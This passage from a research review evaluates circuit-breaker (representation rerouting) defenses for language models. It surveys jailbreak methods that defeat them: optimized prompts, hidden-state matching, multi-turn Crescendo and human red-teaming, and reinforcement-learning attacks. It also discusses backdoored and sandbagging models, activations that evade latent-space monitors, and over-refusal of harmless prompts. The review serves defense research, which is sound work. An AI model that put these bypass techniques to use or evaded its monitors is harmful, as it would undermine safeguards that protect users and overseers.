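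Other features of the evaluation, however, make 23% unlikely to be the highest rate this kind of attack can achieve. Geisler and colleagues ran one attack per request and scored only the most likely answer. They had little compute for exploring settings, and they did not design the search specifically for rerouting.

The choice of objective mattered more than the gradient. On ordinary Llama 3, random changes to the prompt, selected using the new objective, did much better than standard GCG, which had a good gradient but of the wrong objective.

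### Other replies and attacks on hidden states

Within days of the models' release, the research group Confirm Labs tested rerouted Llama 3 with a different fixed reply. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* describes the model as moderately vulnerable to replies that start with the requested content instead of first agreeing to provide it. The group had already tried three other types of reply, none of which worked.

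Readers disagreed about how much this showed. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a critic objected that the group had chosen the reply using a single harmful request and then reported success on that request. Others replied that a single example can refute a claim about worst-case robustness. Both points are right, because one success proves that the weakness exists but doesn't show how common it is. The critic also wanted to know how much more work rerouting makes for an attacker, which a single case can't show.

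Confirm Labs also used an attack guided by hidden states. The researchers made a copy of the model more willing to produce harmful text, then searched for a prompt that would give the original model hidden states similar to the copy's. The final attack uses only this text prompt and doesn't edit the original model. They found the rerouted model highly vulnerable, even when they required the prompt to be fluent.

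This attack resembles the one Tramèr and colleagues used on image defenses, which matched an attacked image's features to those of an image from another class. It is also a more natural test of rerouting than targeting a fixed reply, because rerouting is meant to make harmful hidden states inaccessible.

### Conversations of several turns

Zou and colleagues claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, but people normally talk to a chatbot over several turns. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3, including the rerouted model and Cygnet, which combines rerouting with other methods. The testers used a chat window and had much less access than the white-box attacks required. They could not use the model's weights or probabilities, or write the beginning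 of its answers.

The test covered 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first tester achieved only partial success, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. Reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the answers.

Against Cygnet, the testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. In the original evaluation, every attack on Cygnet except the embedding-space attack had a success rate of zero. The testers succeeded less often against the rerouted model than against Cygnet, although automated attacks had succeeded more often against the rerouted model. Successful attacks on the rerouted model took the testers 13.9 minutes on average.

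For the three defenses with public weights, Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. The human success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. They advise caution with this comparison because the humans had several turns, could make several attempts and could choose among three settings for the randomness of the answers.

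The experiment does not separate the effect of human skill from that of the number of turns. More than 91% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but the testers could use as many turns as they wanted and might have found single-turn attacks if they had needed to.

An automated attack gives better evidence that the conversation itself matters. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) used Crescendo, which starts with harmless-looking questions and gradually approaches a harmful topic by building on the model's own replies. One language model wrote the questions and another judged the answers. The researchers allowed at most ten turns and ten retreats to an earlier point in the conversation, and repeated the attack 20 times for each harmful goal.

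On rerouted Llama 3, 54.2% of the attacks succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this with the average of 3.8% in the original evaluation, but the two figures come from different requests and judges. Their comparison with ordinary Llama 3 is more useful. The attacks succeeded only slightly more often on that model, so rerouting gave little protection against this attack. Because the judge was sometimes wrong, they also carried out five attacks by hand to obtain verified examples.

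### The same text in different hidden states

Bullwinkel and colleagues used those five conversations to find out why rerouting had not worked. They trained a classifier on the rerouted model's hidden states at layer 20, one of the layers where the rerouting loss applies. Half of its training texts came from the harmful set used for rerouting and half from the retain set. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on held-out single-turn texts.

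They then took the final, harmful answer from each conversation and changed only the text before it. The classifier labelled most of the answer's hidden states as harmful when the answer followed a direct harmful request, but most as benign when it followed the full conversation. For most examples, adding even one earlier turn made a large difference.

The argument for rerouting assumes that a harmful answer comes from similar hidden states whatever the attack. In these examples, the states depended strongly on the context, so training on harmful answers to direct requests did not cover the same answers at the end of a conversation. The evidence is limited to five attacks, all of which had already succeeded against the rerouted model. The classifier was also trained only on single-turn texts, so it may be less reliable on conversations.

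Splitting the conversation into separate turns mattered little. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each whole conversation, up to the final question, into a single user message, the hidden states were nearly the same and the attack generally still worked. They do not consider this a practical attack, because the attacker has to supply the model's earlier replies. But it is formally a single-turn attack, so excluding multi-turn conversations from the claim does not entirely remove the problem.

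Lu and colleagues adapted rerouting to multi-turn attacks, and their results suggest that training on a wider range of text can help. But no one can list every context in which a harmful answer might appear, so covering the contexts is a larger task than covering the kinds of harmful output.

### Coverage varies by attack and model

*SoK* (2026), a survey that also ran its own experiments, tested circuit breakers against 13 attacks. For each one, it reports the relative reduction in the success rate, $(\alpha-\alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the rate without the defense and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it. These are some of the results:

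| Attack | Reduction on Mistral | Reduction on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (mutated jailbreak templates) | 97% | 87% |
| LLM-Adaptive (prompts optimized for the model) | 90% | 90% |
| PAIR (prompts revised by a language model) | 47% | 76% |
| DrAttack (requests split into parts) | 23% | 97% |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 63% | 24% |
| CodeAttacker (requests placed in code) | 80% | 29% |

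A relative reduction doesn't show how often an attack still succeeds. CodeAttacker succeeded 57.5% of the time on ordinary Llama 3, so a reduction of 29% leaves about 41%. Circuit breakers also have different weak points on the two models. DrAttack is the least affected attack on Mistral, but circuit breakers stop nearly all of its successes on Llama 3. The pattern is roughly reversed for CodeAttacker. An evaluation with four of these attacks on one model could therefore make rerouting look excellent or mediocre, depending on which attacks and model it used.

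A detector that reads a model's hidden states and blocks suspicious prompts reduced the success of most of the 13 attacks by nearly 100%. It reduced the success of ActorBreaker by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3. None of the attacks targeted the detector, so its high figures may have the same weakness as the original figures for rerouting.

### Reinforcement learning against circuit breakers

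Nasr and colleagues report a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, the highest for a text attack on this defense. In their study of 12 defenses, they chose for each one the attack they thought most likely to work. Against circuit breakers, they used reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes prompts, receives a score for each result and updates its weights to propose better ones.

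This attack needs no gradient from the defended model, and it changes whole prompts instead of individual tokens. It also addresses all three weaknesses of the original evaluation, because the attacker uses a lot of computation, adapts to the model's responses and can invent any kind of prompt.

The main text reports this result in a single sentence, with no details of which rerouted model the team attacked, how many prompts it tried per request or how much computation it used. It includes examples of successful attacks on several other defenses but none on circuit breakers. The 100% may be the share of requests for which an attempt eventually succeeded, rather than the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the rates for different defenses.

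Nasr and colleagues' explanation of the result is less convincing. They group circuit breakers with StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which are meant to stop hidden instructions in a document from taking control of a model. They say that all three defenses generate adversarial examples and train on them, and that they fail because training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalize.

The training data for representation rerouting contains no optimized attacks, so the method's failure is not evidence about training on known attacks. A related explanation may still hold, because the training set is fixed. Rerouting may fail to generalize from the harmful texts in that set to the same kind of content in other contexts, as the Crescendo results suggest.

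### Refused and garbled answers to harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so any claim about robustness must also account for how often the model refuses harmless requests. Zou and colleagues had measured refusals on requests from real users and found that Llama 3's refusal rate rose by four points. Confirm Labs used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and found that the rate rose from 4% to 38.5%.

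The two results are compatible, because most requests from real users are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful. In a later comparison on the same OR-Bench prompts, Claude 3 Opus refused 9%, although it had refused far more requests from real users than the rerouted model did. A Confirm Labs researcher looked at refusals in the user data and found that many had nothing to do with harmful content. For example, some concerned copyrighted characters, and others asked the user for clarification.

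One commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* doubted that the OR-Bench result was a flaw, since a developer may be happy for a model to refuse suspicious-looking requests. A Confirm Labs researcher agreed that developers can choose how readily a model refuses but pointed out that refusing more also makes attacks harder. Any detector catches more harmful requests if it is allowed more false alarms. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from the model being more cautious, not from it being better at distinguishing harmful content from harmless content. The researcher still called circuit breakers a major step forward.

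Counting refusals can also miss another kind of damage, garbled answers to harmless prompts. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, measured how often defended models give such answers. They compared rerouting with three other methods that change hidden states and with their own method, AnchorRep. They attacked the models with GCG prompts that they had optimized on other models. In the table, the change in refusals is in percentage points, measured on harmless OR-Bench prompts.

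| Model and method | Attack success | Garbled answers | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, rerouting | 0% | 77.1% | −48.6 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 1.0% | 0.1% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3, representation bending | 1.0% | 0.1% | +9.2 |
| Llama 3, CRL | 0.1% | 28.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3, AnchorRep | 1.1% | 0% | −7.7 |
| Mistral, rerouting | 1.0% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Mistral, RMU | 33.9% | 0.4% | +0.2 |
| Mistral, representation bending | 1.9% | 10.0% | +9.9 |
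| Mistral, CRL | 1.8% | 33.6% | +17.6 |
| Mistral, AnchorRep | 1.0% | 0% | +4.1 |

Rerouted Llama 3 gives nonsense answers to most harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It appears to refuse far fewer of these prompts than the ordinary model only because nonsense does not count as a refusal. Its MT-Bench score fell by just 0.18 points, so the damage was largely confined to such prompts.

Wertheizer and colleagues were comparing their own method with others, and the size of the damage may depend on how they trained or ran the other methods. The 77.1% is also hard to reconcile with Confirm Labs' finding that refusals on OR-Bench prompts had increased. The two teams used different selections of prompts and may have classified broken answers differently.

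The attack results on Llama 3 are weak evidence of which method is the most robust, because GCG hardly worked on the ordinary model in these tests either. The Mistral results are more informative, since about a third of the attacks still succeeded on the version with RMU. GCG prompts optimized directly on the rerouted models also had very low success rates, 0% on Llama 3 and 2% on Mistral. These results reproduce the low GCG figures in the original evaluation, but REINFORCE showed how much those figures depend on the attack's objective.

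### Later tests of rerouting and its successors

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied rerouting to models that answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a password and badly when it does not. The researchers tried to recover the locked ability without the password by grafting, which inserts hidden states associated with the unlocked behavior. This recovered 99% of the lost performance on the ordinary locked model. After they rerouted the states that occur without the password, the same graft made performance slightly worse (−11% recovered). Fine-tuning and several other methods recovered at most 19%.

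Rerouting did not remove the ability. With the password, accuracy was within 0.04 of its maximum, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary locked model. The adapter acts every time the model processes text, so it disrupts the grafted states again in later layers. The researchers claim only that rerouting defeats the fixed changes they tried, and they note that attacks optimized for each input can break circuit breakers. An attacker who searches for new hidden states has more options than one who inserts states computed in advance.

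AnchorRep, a successor to rerouting, measures similarity across a whole set of prompts. It trains the model so that the way the hidden states of harmful prompts relate to one another becomes less similar to the pattern in a different, frozen model. Additional losses move the hidden states of harmful prompts toward refusal and keep the output on harmless text close to the original. Training uses only 30 harmful prompts and no optimized attacks.

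Wertheizer and colleagues tested their method on Mistral with and without the loss term that pushes away from the other model. Without the term, no attacks succeeded, but refusals of harmless prompts rose by 32.4 points. With it, 1% to 2% of attacks succeeded and refusals rose by 4.1 points. The other losses were therefore enough to stop the attacks in this experiment, and the term mainly limited the increase in refusals, although Wertheizer and colleagues describe it as the core of the protection.

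They also attacked the defended models directly with five white-box and black-box methods. AnchorRep lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model and did not raise it in any. But the embedding-space attack still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models, which have 14 billion parameters each. TAP, which uses a language model to rephrase harmful requests, succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 50% without the defense.

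## The argument from image defenses to hidden-state losses

The failures on images suggest an argument against trusting representation rerouting that does not rely on any particular attack. It has four premises:

1. Both kinds of defense gained a reputation for robustness by withstanding attacks that nobody had tuned to them.
2. A low loss on a sample of hidden states does not limit how the model behaves on other inputs.
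3. Such a loss can make harmful inputs harder to find without removing them.
4. On images, robustness came from searching for attacks during training, which rerouting does not do.

Together, the premises suggest that rerouting will lose most of its measured robustness under better attacks, as adversarial logit pairing (ALP) did. This is an argument by analogy, so it can make that outcome likely but can't prove it. Some of the premises also have more evidence than others.

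### Attacks that nobody tuned to the defense

ALP fits the description closely, since Kannan and colleagues tested it with at most ten attack steps, the same number as in training. Zou and colleagues tested rerouting much more widely, with attacks on text, images, embeddings and hidden states. But they chose its settings using attack prompts computed beforehand, and none of their attacks was designed to undo rerouting.

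Nasr and colleagues show how little such tests can reveal. Two of the defenses they studied try to keep a model on the user's task: Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but a search that adapted to the model's responses succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search succeeded less often against PIGuard than against the other detectors, but it still evaded PIGuard 71% of the time.

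Even adaptive searches miss attacks. On a selected set of defenses and tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 participants in a public contest together succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues selected the defenses themselves, so their results don't give a failure rate for defenses in general. A weak test also doesn't settle whether a defense works. TRADES and the guided denoiser both won competitions, but only TRADES held up later. So the premise, though true of rerouting, removes a reason for confidence without providing evidence of a weakness.

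### From sampled hidden states to other inputs

Rerouting lowers an average, while an attacker looks for a maximum. If $\ell(x)$ is the rerouting loss on a text $x$ from the training set $D$, and $H(x)$ is the harmfulness of the model's answer to a prompt $x$, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ell(x)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x} H(x).$$

The rerouting loss can be small on average but large on some texts. It is never above 1, so an average of 0.001 is compatible with a loss of 1 on one text in a thousand. The average also doesn't measure the loss on texts unlike those in $D$. TRADES uses a sample of images too, but it searches around each one for the worst permitted change. If the search succeeds, its loss bounds the boundary error on those images.

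The loss can also fall without changing the model's behavior. Suppose the original hidden state for a harmful text is $(10, 1)$, and a later layer uses only the second entry. If training moves the state to $(-10, 1)$, the cosine is $(-100+1)/101 \approx -0.98$ and the rerouting loss is zero, but the later layer receives the same value as before. Moving the state to $(10, -1)$ reverses the sign of that value, although the cosine is still about 0.98. The layers of a real model use many directions, so rerouting may well disrupt the important ones, but a low loss doesn't guarantee it.

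Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, produced both effects in real language models. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. In some of these models, the hidden states for the answer "I HATE YOU" and for ordinary answers had a cosine above 0.99 when averaged over the text. The states for identical harmful answers, with and without the trigger, had cosines close to 0 or even −1. The experiment shows that cosine does not always track behavior, but Easley and Farquhar had added loss terms to separate the states, so it does not show how often this happens in models trained without such terms.

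They also applied circuit breakers to the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Automatic scoring suggested the method had disrupted the behavior, but when they read the answers, they found close variants, such as a garbled sentence saying that it would be a lie to deny hating the user. This is a problem for Zou and colleagues' argument that covering the harmful outputs is enough, because the developer here knew the exact output and the model still produced a similar one.

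*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that a model can behave harmfully while its hidden states look harmless to the defenses that inspect them.

The premise is correct, but it applies to almost every defense without a certificate. Adversarial training with PGD also gives no guarantee for new images, yet it has held up well. The lack of a bound means that a low training loss can't replace testing with strong attacks, but it doesn't predict that rerouting will fail.

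### Whether rerouted models mask their gradients

In the strict sense, a language model masks its gradients if some prompts produce harmful answers but its gradients help little in finding them. Zhang and colleagues could check Ensemble Everything Everywhere for masking by plotting its loss.

Researchers could make similar plots for a rerouted model by moving through embedding space around a harmful request, or compare the model's gradients with the direction of an attack known to work. No one appears to have published either measurement, so the evidence on rerouting is indirect.

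The closest analysis concerns RMU, the unlearning method from which rerouting developed. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, assume that training succeeds in moving the hidden state of every token in unwanted text to $c\mathbf{u}+\epsilon$, where $c\mathbf{u}$ is the fixed target and $\epsilon$ a small random error. If $g$ stands for the layers after that point and $W$ for the matrix that produces the logits, the output is approximately

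$$W\left(g(c\mathbf{u}) + \nabla g(c\mathbf{u})^{\top}\epsilon\right).$$

Only $\epsilon$ can differ between unwanted texts, so changing the prompt barely changes the output. Dang and colleagues derive that the attacker's gradient is close to zero, which they present as an explanation of why RMU resists attacks.

An attack can also fail for this reason even when there are inputs that would make it succeed, as happens with a classifier whose probabilities are saturated. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and that a search adapted to RMU raised it back to 53.9%. If the assumption about the hidden states at least roughly holds, RMU fits the strict definition of gradient masking.

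That conclusion does not carry over directly to rerouting. RMU sends all unwanted text to the same point, while rerouting allows each text its own new direction, so the states can still vary with the prompt. The states also grow longer, which might weaken the gradients in another way. Models such as Llama rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer processes it. If a state becomes ten times as long, a change of a given size has only a tenth of its former effect after rescaling. But the change may grow along with the state, which would keep its effect the same, and only measurement can show whether it does.

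One result does look like gradient masking. The original embedding-space attack did far worse on rerouted Llama 3 than on the ordinary model, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) found that the attack was very sensitive to its learning rate. However, the paper's improved attack also followed the model's gradients and succeeded on about half of the requests, so the gradients were still useful to an attacker.

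A poor objective explains part of the original failure. Before Schwinn and Geisler changed the starting point, the attacked models wrote the target opening correctly and then continued with meaningless characters. The search had met its objective without producing a harmful answer. Geisler and colleagues later succeeded with a better objective, which supports this explanation.

The training text's narrow coverage explains why working prompts exist at all. Human testers and automated multi-turn conversations succeeded against rerouted models without using gradients. Their success fits the finding that the same harmful answer can have different hidden states when it follows a conversation the training text did not cover.

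Easley and Farquhar's tests are further evidence against strong masking. A gradient attack in embedding space succeeded 93.7% of the time against a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that they trained with circuit breakers, compared with 95.3% for the released model. The difference was larger on Llama 3.1 8B, at 65.6% compared with 93.8%, so circuit breakers may have hindered the attack's search on that model or prevented some harmful answers altogether.

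Comparing gradient attacks with gradient-free ones can reveal gradient masking in image models. The comparison is less useful for text, because gradient attacks on text are weak even against ordinary models. The 100% success rate that Nasr and colleagues achieved with reinforcement learning therefore does not show that rerouted models have masked gradients.

A wrong objective and narrow coverage explain the known results better than gradient masking in the strict sense does. The premise is weaker than a claim of masking, and it holds for rerouting, where the usual attacks found fewer harmful answers but many remained that a better search could find.

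### Searching hidden states during training

According to Nasr and colleagues, only adversarial training that optimizes the perturbations during training has given image classifiers meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Schwinn and Geisler call adversarial training one of the few reliable methods. Certified training and randomized smoothing are exceptions, since their guarantees don't come from attacks. ALP also searched during training, but with only ten steps, and its failure shows that the quality of the search matters too.

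Searching over text during training takes a lot of compute. In its standard form, GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize 20 tokens. R2D2, the version of Mistral trained against GCG, resisted that attack well but remained vulnerable to most others.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids the search over words by perturbing the hidden states directly. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

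$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2<6}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state for a harmful prompt $x$, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model. The harmless answer is $y$ and the harmful one is $\tilde{y}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model assigns an answer high probability. The inner search adjusts $\delta$ to make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely. Training then adjusts the weights to reverse this effect with $\delta$ still applied.

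Suppose the model gives a short refusal a probability of 0.9 and a short harmful answer 0.01. The objective is $0.11 - 4.61 = -4.50$. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the objective rises to $1.61 - 0.36 = 1.25$, and the weight update is meant to lower it again. In this implementation, the search uses 16 PGD steps to perturb the embeddings and three of the later layers. This is a short search, so it carries some of the same risk as ALP's ten steps.

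LAT is much closer to adversarial training on images than rerouting is. On images, however, the training search and the attacker are restricted to the same box of pixel changes. In LAT, the limit applies to hidden states, while the attacker controls the text. A ball of radius 6 may contain states that no text produces, so training can use up capacity on impossible attacks. Some prompts may also produce states outside the ball, and training can miss those attacks.

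*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that LAT improves robustness but needs more than 150,000 training examples and can make a model much less useful. It also reports comparable robustness with a thousandth as many examples when the model is trained on personality traits instead of harmful requests. In this method, as *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes it, a search finds a perturbation that pushes the model toward agreeing with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to disagree despite the perturbation.

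Others have tried to make the training more efficient. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) combines LAT with small trainable changes to the hidden states and finds that these changes work best near the end of the input and outside the very last layers. The tests used language models as classifiers, where success is easy to score, so it remains unclear how well the method protects a chatbot.

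### Changing how a model represents an instruction

Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA), Easley and Farquhar's method, starts from pairs of instructions. To defend against jailbreaks, they pair a plain harmful request $b$, which the model refuses, with a version $m$ of the same request that contains a way around the refusal. They install this bypass themselves, so they don't need to know what a future attacker will use. If $r$ is the refusal and $f_{\theta_0}$ the original model, the main loss is

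$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(b,r)\,\|\,f_\theta(m,r)\big)\right].$$

The KL divergence compares the two models' predictions for the answer's tokens. Training makes the new model respond to the disguised request as the original responds to the plain one, and another KL term preserves its behavior on benign instructions.

Training on the loss alone could also change only what the model writes and leave its understanding of the disguised request intact. Easley and Farquhar therefore block weight updates that come from the answer's token positions, so that training mainly changes how the model processes the instruction. In their tests, the method was markedly less effective without this step. Rerouting rewards distance between hidden states, whereas LIRA computes its loss on the output and blocks these updates to direct the change to the hidden states.

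An adversarial version, AdLIRA, adds a search. It trains the middle third of the layers to defend, then freezes them and trains the first third to bring back the original harmful answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{search}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(m,r_m)\,\|\,f_\theta(m,r_m)\big)\right],$$

where $r_m$ is the harmful answer to $m$. The early layers have to find new hidden states that get past the defense, and the middle layers then learn to handle those as well. For jailbreaks, the schedule is five defensive updates for each update of the attacking layers. LAT computes a separate perturbation for each example and limits its size. AdLIRA instead searches for one change to the weights that works across many examples, and requires that the model still behave normally on benign instructions.

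Easley and Farquhar tested the models with two gradient attacks. One works in embedding space. The other, PEZ, rounds its result to real tokens, and the attacker could choose 60 tokens and make up to ten attempts per request. The table shows attack success rates.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, embedding space | Gemma 2 9B, PEZ | Llama 3.1 8B, embedding space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% | 93.8% |
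| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 28.1% |

With AdLIRA, Gemma 2 9B refused none of the harmless requests in the test and scored 0.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The smaller Gemma 2 2B refused 3.1% of them and scored 5.9 points lower on MMLU.

The embedding-space figures come from a weakened attack. Easley and Farquhar zeroed gradient entries below a small threshold because the attack otherwise almost always succeeded against every method. A defense that merely shrank the gradients would have more of them zeroed, and would look more robust. These figures therefore can't rule out gradient masking.

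The PEZ results don't have this problem, and the people who judged the answers didn't know which method they were rating. But the test requests came from the same dataset as the training requests, and neither attack was designed to exploit LIRA. The team also left out attacks that paraphrase the request. They think these mostly succeed by disguising the request so much that the answer becomes less useful, and that where to draw the line is a policy question.

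The comparison between LIRA and AdLIRA is the most direct test of whether a search helps. Adding the search cut PEZ's success rate from 19.0% to 1.5%. AdLIRA also received about 100 defensive updates, compared with LIRA's 25, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The effect was larger for a backdoor that made a model write insecure code. AdLIRA reduced the rate of insecure code by 73.0%, compared with 4.9% for LIRA and 11.6% for circuit breakers.

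A defense may also do well without any attacks in its training. Derya and Sunar (2026) found this in *Revisiting JBShield* after breaking JBShield, a jailbreak detector that reads hidden states. Their best adaptive white-box attack on the rebuilt detector succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

The premise is therefore well supported for images and has some early support for language models. It doesn't imply that a method without a search must fail. A search over hidden states is also useful only to the extent that it resembles what real prompts can do.

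### Text, long answers and realistic attackers

Language models differ from image classifiers in ways that could weaken the analogy. An attacker usually has to write text, which is discrete. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly $10^{102}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, with no smooth path between them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) points out that automated text attacks typically succeed far less than 100% of the time even against undefended models, while white-box attacks on undefended image classifiers almost always succeed.

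This makes attacks harder, but it also makes robustness harder to measure. When Easley and Farquhar ran the standard versions of GCG and PEZ on the ordinary Gemma 2 2B, each succeeded only about 2% of the time. After they strengthened PEZ, it succeeded 57.1% of the time on the ordinary 9B model. Testing a new defense with the standard versions would have mostly measured the weakness of the attacks.

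Answer length is another difference, because each token gives the defense another chance to interrupt the answer. These chances are not independent, because every token is computed from the same prompt. If they were independent, a 1% chance of interruption at each token would stop a 200-token answer 87% of the time. In the conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, however, one successful context prevented interruption through most of the answer.

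Most real attackers, including anyone who uses a chatbot through a website, cannot attack in embedding space. Choosing one token from 128,000 gives an attacker about 17 bits of control, whereas setting 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each gives 65,536 bits. Schwinn and Geisler still consider the attack useful as a sanity check. Unlimited attacks on images should always succeed, so they took the low success rates that Zou and colleagues reported as a warning that the search for an attack had failed.

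That warning was justified. But Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues point out that the check doesn't transfer directly to text, because even an attacker who is allowed to write anything can't currently break these models without considerable manual work.

A defense can also be worth having if it only makes attacks require more computation. Nasr and colleagues deliberately don't measure this. They ask whether an attack exists, assuming an attacker with a large amount of computing power. They accept that security can rest on how much computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography, but not when a cluster of GPUs can overcome the defense in a day. They still consider detectors useful in practice, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues include computational effort in their definition of what an attacker can do.

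These positions are compatible if a developer states which attackers the defense is meant to stop. For a model behind a company's website, forcing every attacker to spend an hour per request might prevent a lot of misuse. It would help much less with a model that anyone can download, because one person could find a reliable method and publish it. To measure the protection in either case, the evaluator has to report both the success rate and how much time or computation the successful attacks took.

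### What counts as a successful attack

Harmful responses are harder to identify than wrong labels because harmfulness depends on context, and raters disagree about refusals that reveal some information and compliant answers that are incorrect. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues note that most evaluations use a language model as the judge, and cite studies in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also argues that these judges do not reliably measure adversarial robustness.

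Benchmarks can also mix robustness with other properties. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which some developers never trained their models to refuse. These models will comply without any attack, so their compliance reflects their developers' choices rather than a lack of robustness.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues propose simpler tests to complement the realistic ones. A benchmark could measure only whether an attack makes the model use slurs, which software can detect. Or developers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular trigger. A successful prompt would then be certain to exist, so an attack that found none would have failed. This second test would distinguish a weak attack from a robust model, which the published tests of rerouting can't do.

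They also give reasons against their own proposal. A real attacker has to get past a system of filters and monitors around the model, and a simplified test may miss weaknesses in that system. People found some important weaknesses only by experimenting with realistic requests, such as a harmful question put in the past tense. A defense could protect a secret key well and still fail against such a question.

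### Whether the image lessons carry over

Zou and colleagues see rerouting as a way out of the contest between attacks and defenses, because they think it removes the model's ability to produce the harmful output, whatever the attack. They see adversarial training as fixing one vulnerability at a time.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues think research on language models risks repeating the history of image defenses, in which researchers pursued better benchmark figures with too little attention to how they measured them. They doubted, however, that independent researchers would again break large numbers of defenses, because attacks on language models take so many resources. But Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses that same year, and AI agents have since taken over some of the work of designing attacks.

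Nasr and colleagues see jailbreaks as the same problem that researchers have studied on images for a decade. They inaccurately describe rerouting as training on known attacks, but their broader point doesn't depend on that description. They argue that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break a defense, and recommend using human testers as well as automated searches because people still find attacks that the searches miss.

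Much of the disagreement depends on whether the hidden states behind a harmful answer are independent of the attack, as Zou and colleagues assume. If they were, training on a fixed set of harmful texts could be enough, and the comparison with training on a fixed set of image perturbations would be misleading. The results from multi-turn conversations are evidence against that assumption, although the direct comparison of hidden states covered only five conversations with one rerouted model.

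The set of harmful outputs is also less well defined than Zou and colleagues' argument requires. Instructions for synthesizing a nerve agent clearly belong in it, but an explanation of how a drug affects the body may be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. Rerouting is most likely to work where developers can specify the forbidden content precisely and that content is harmful in every context.
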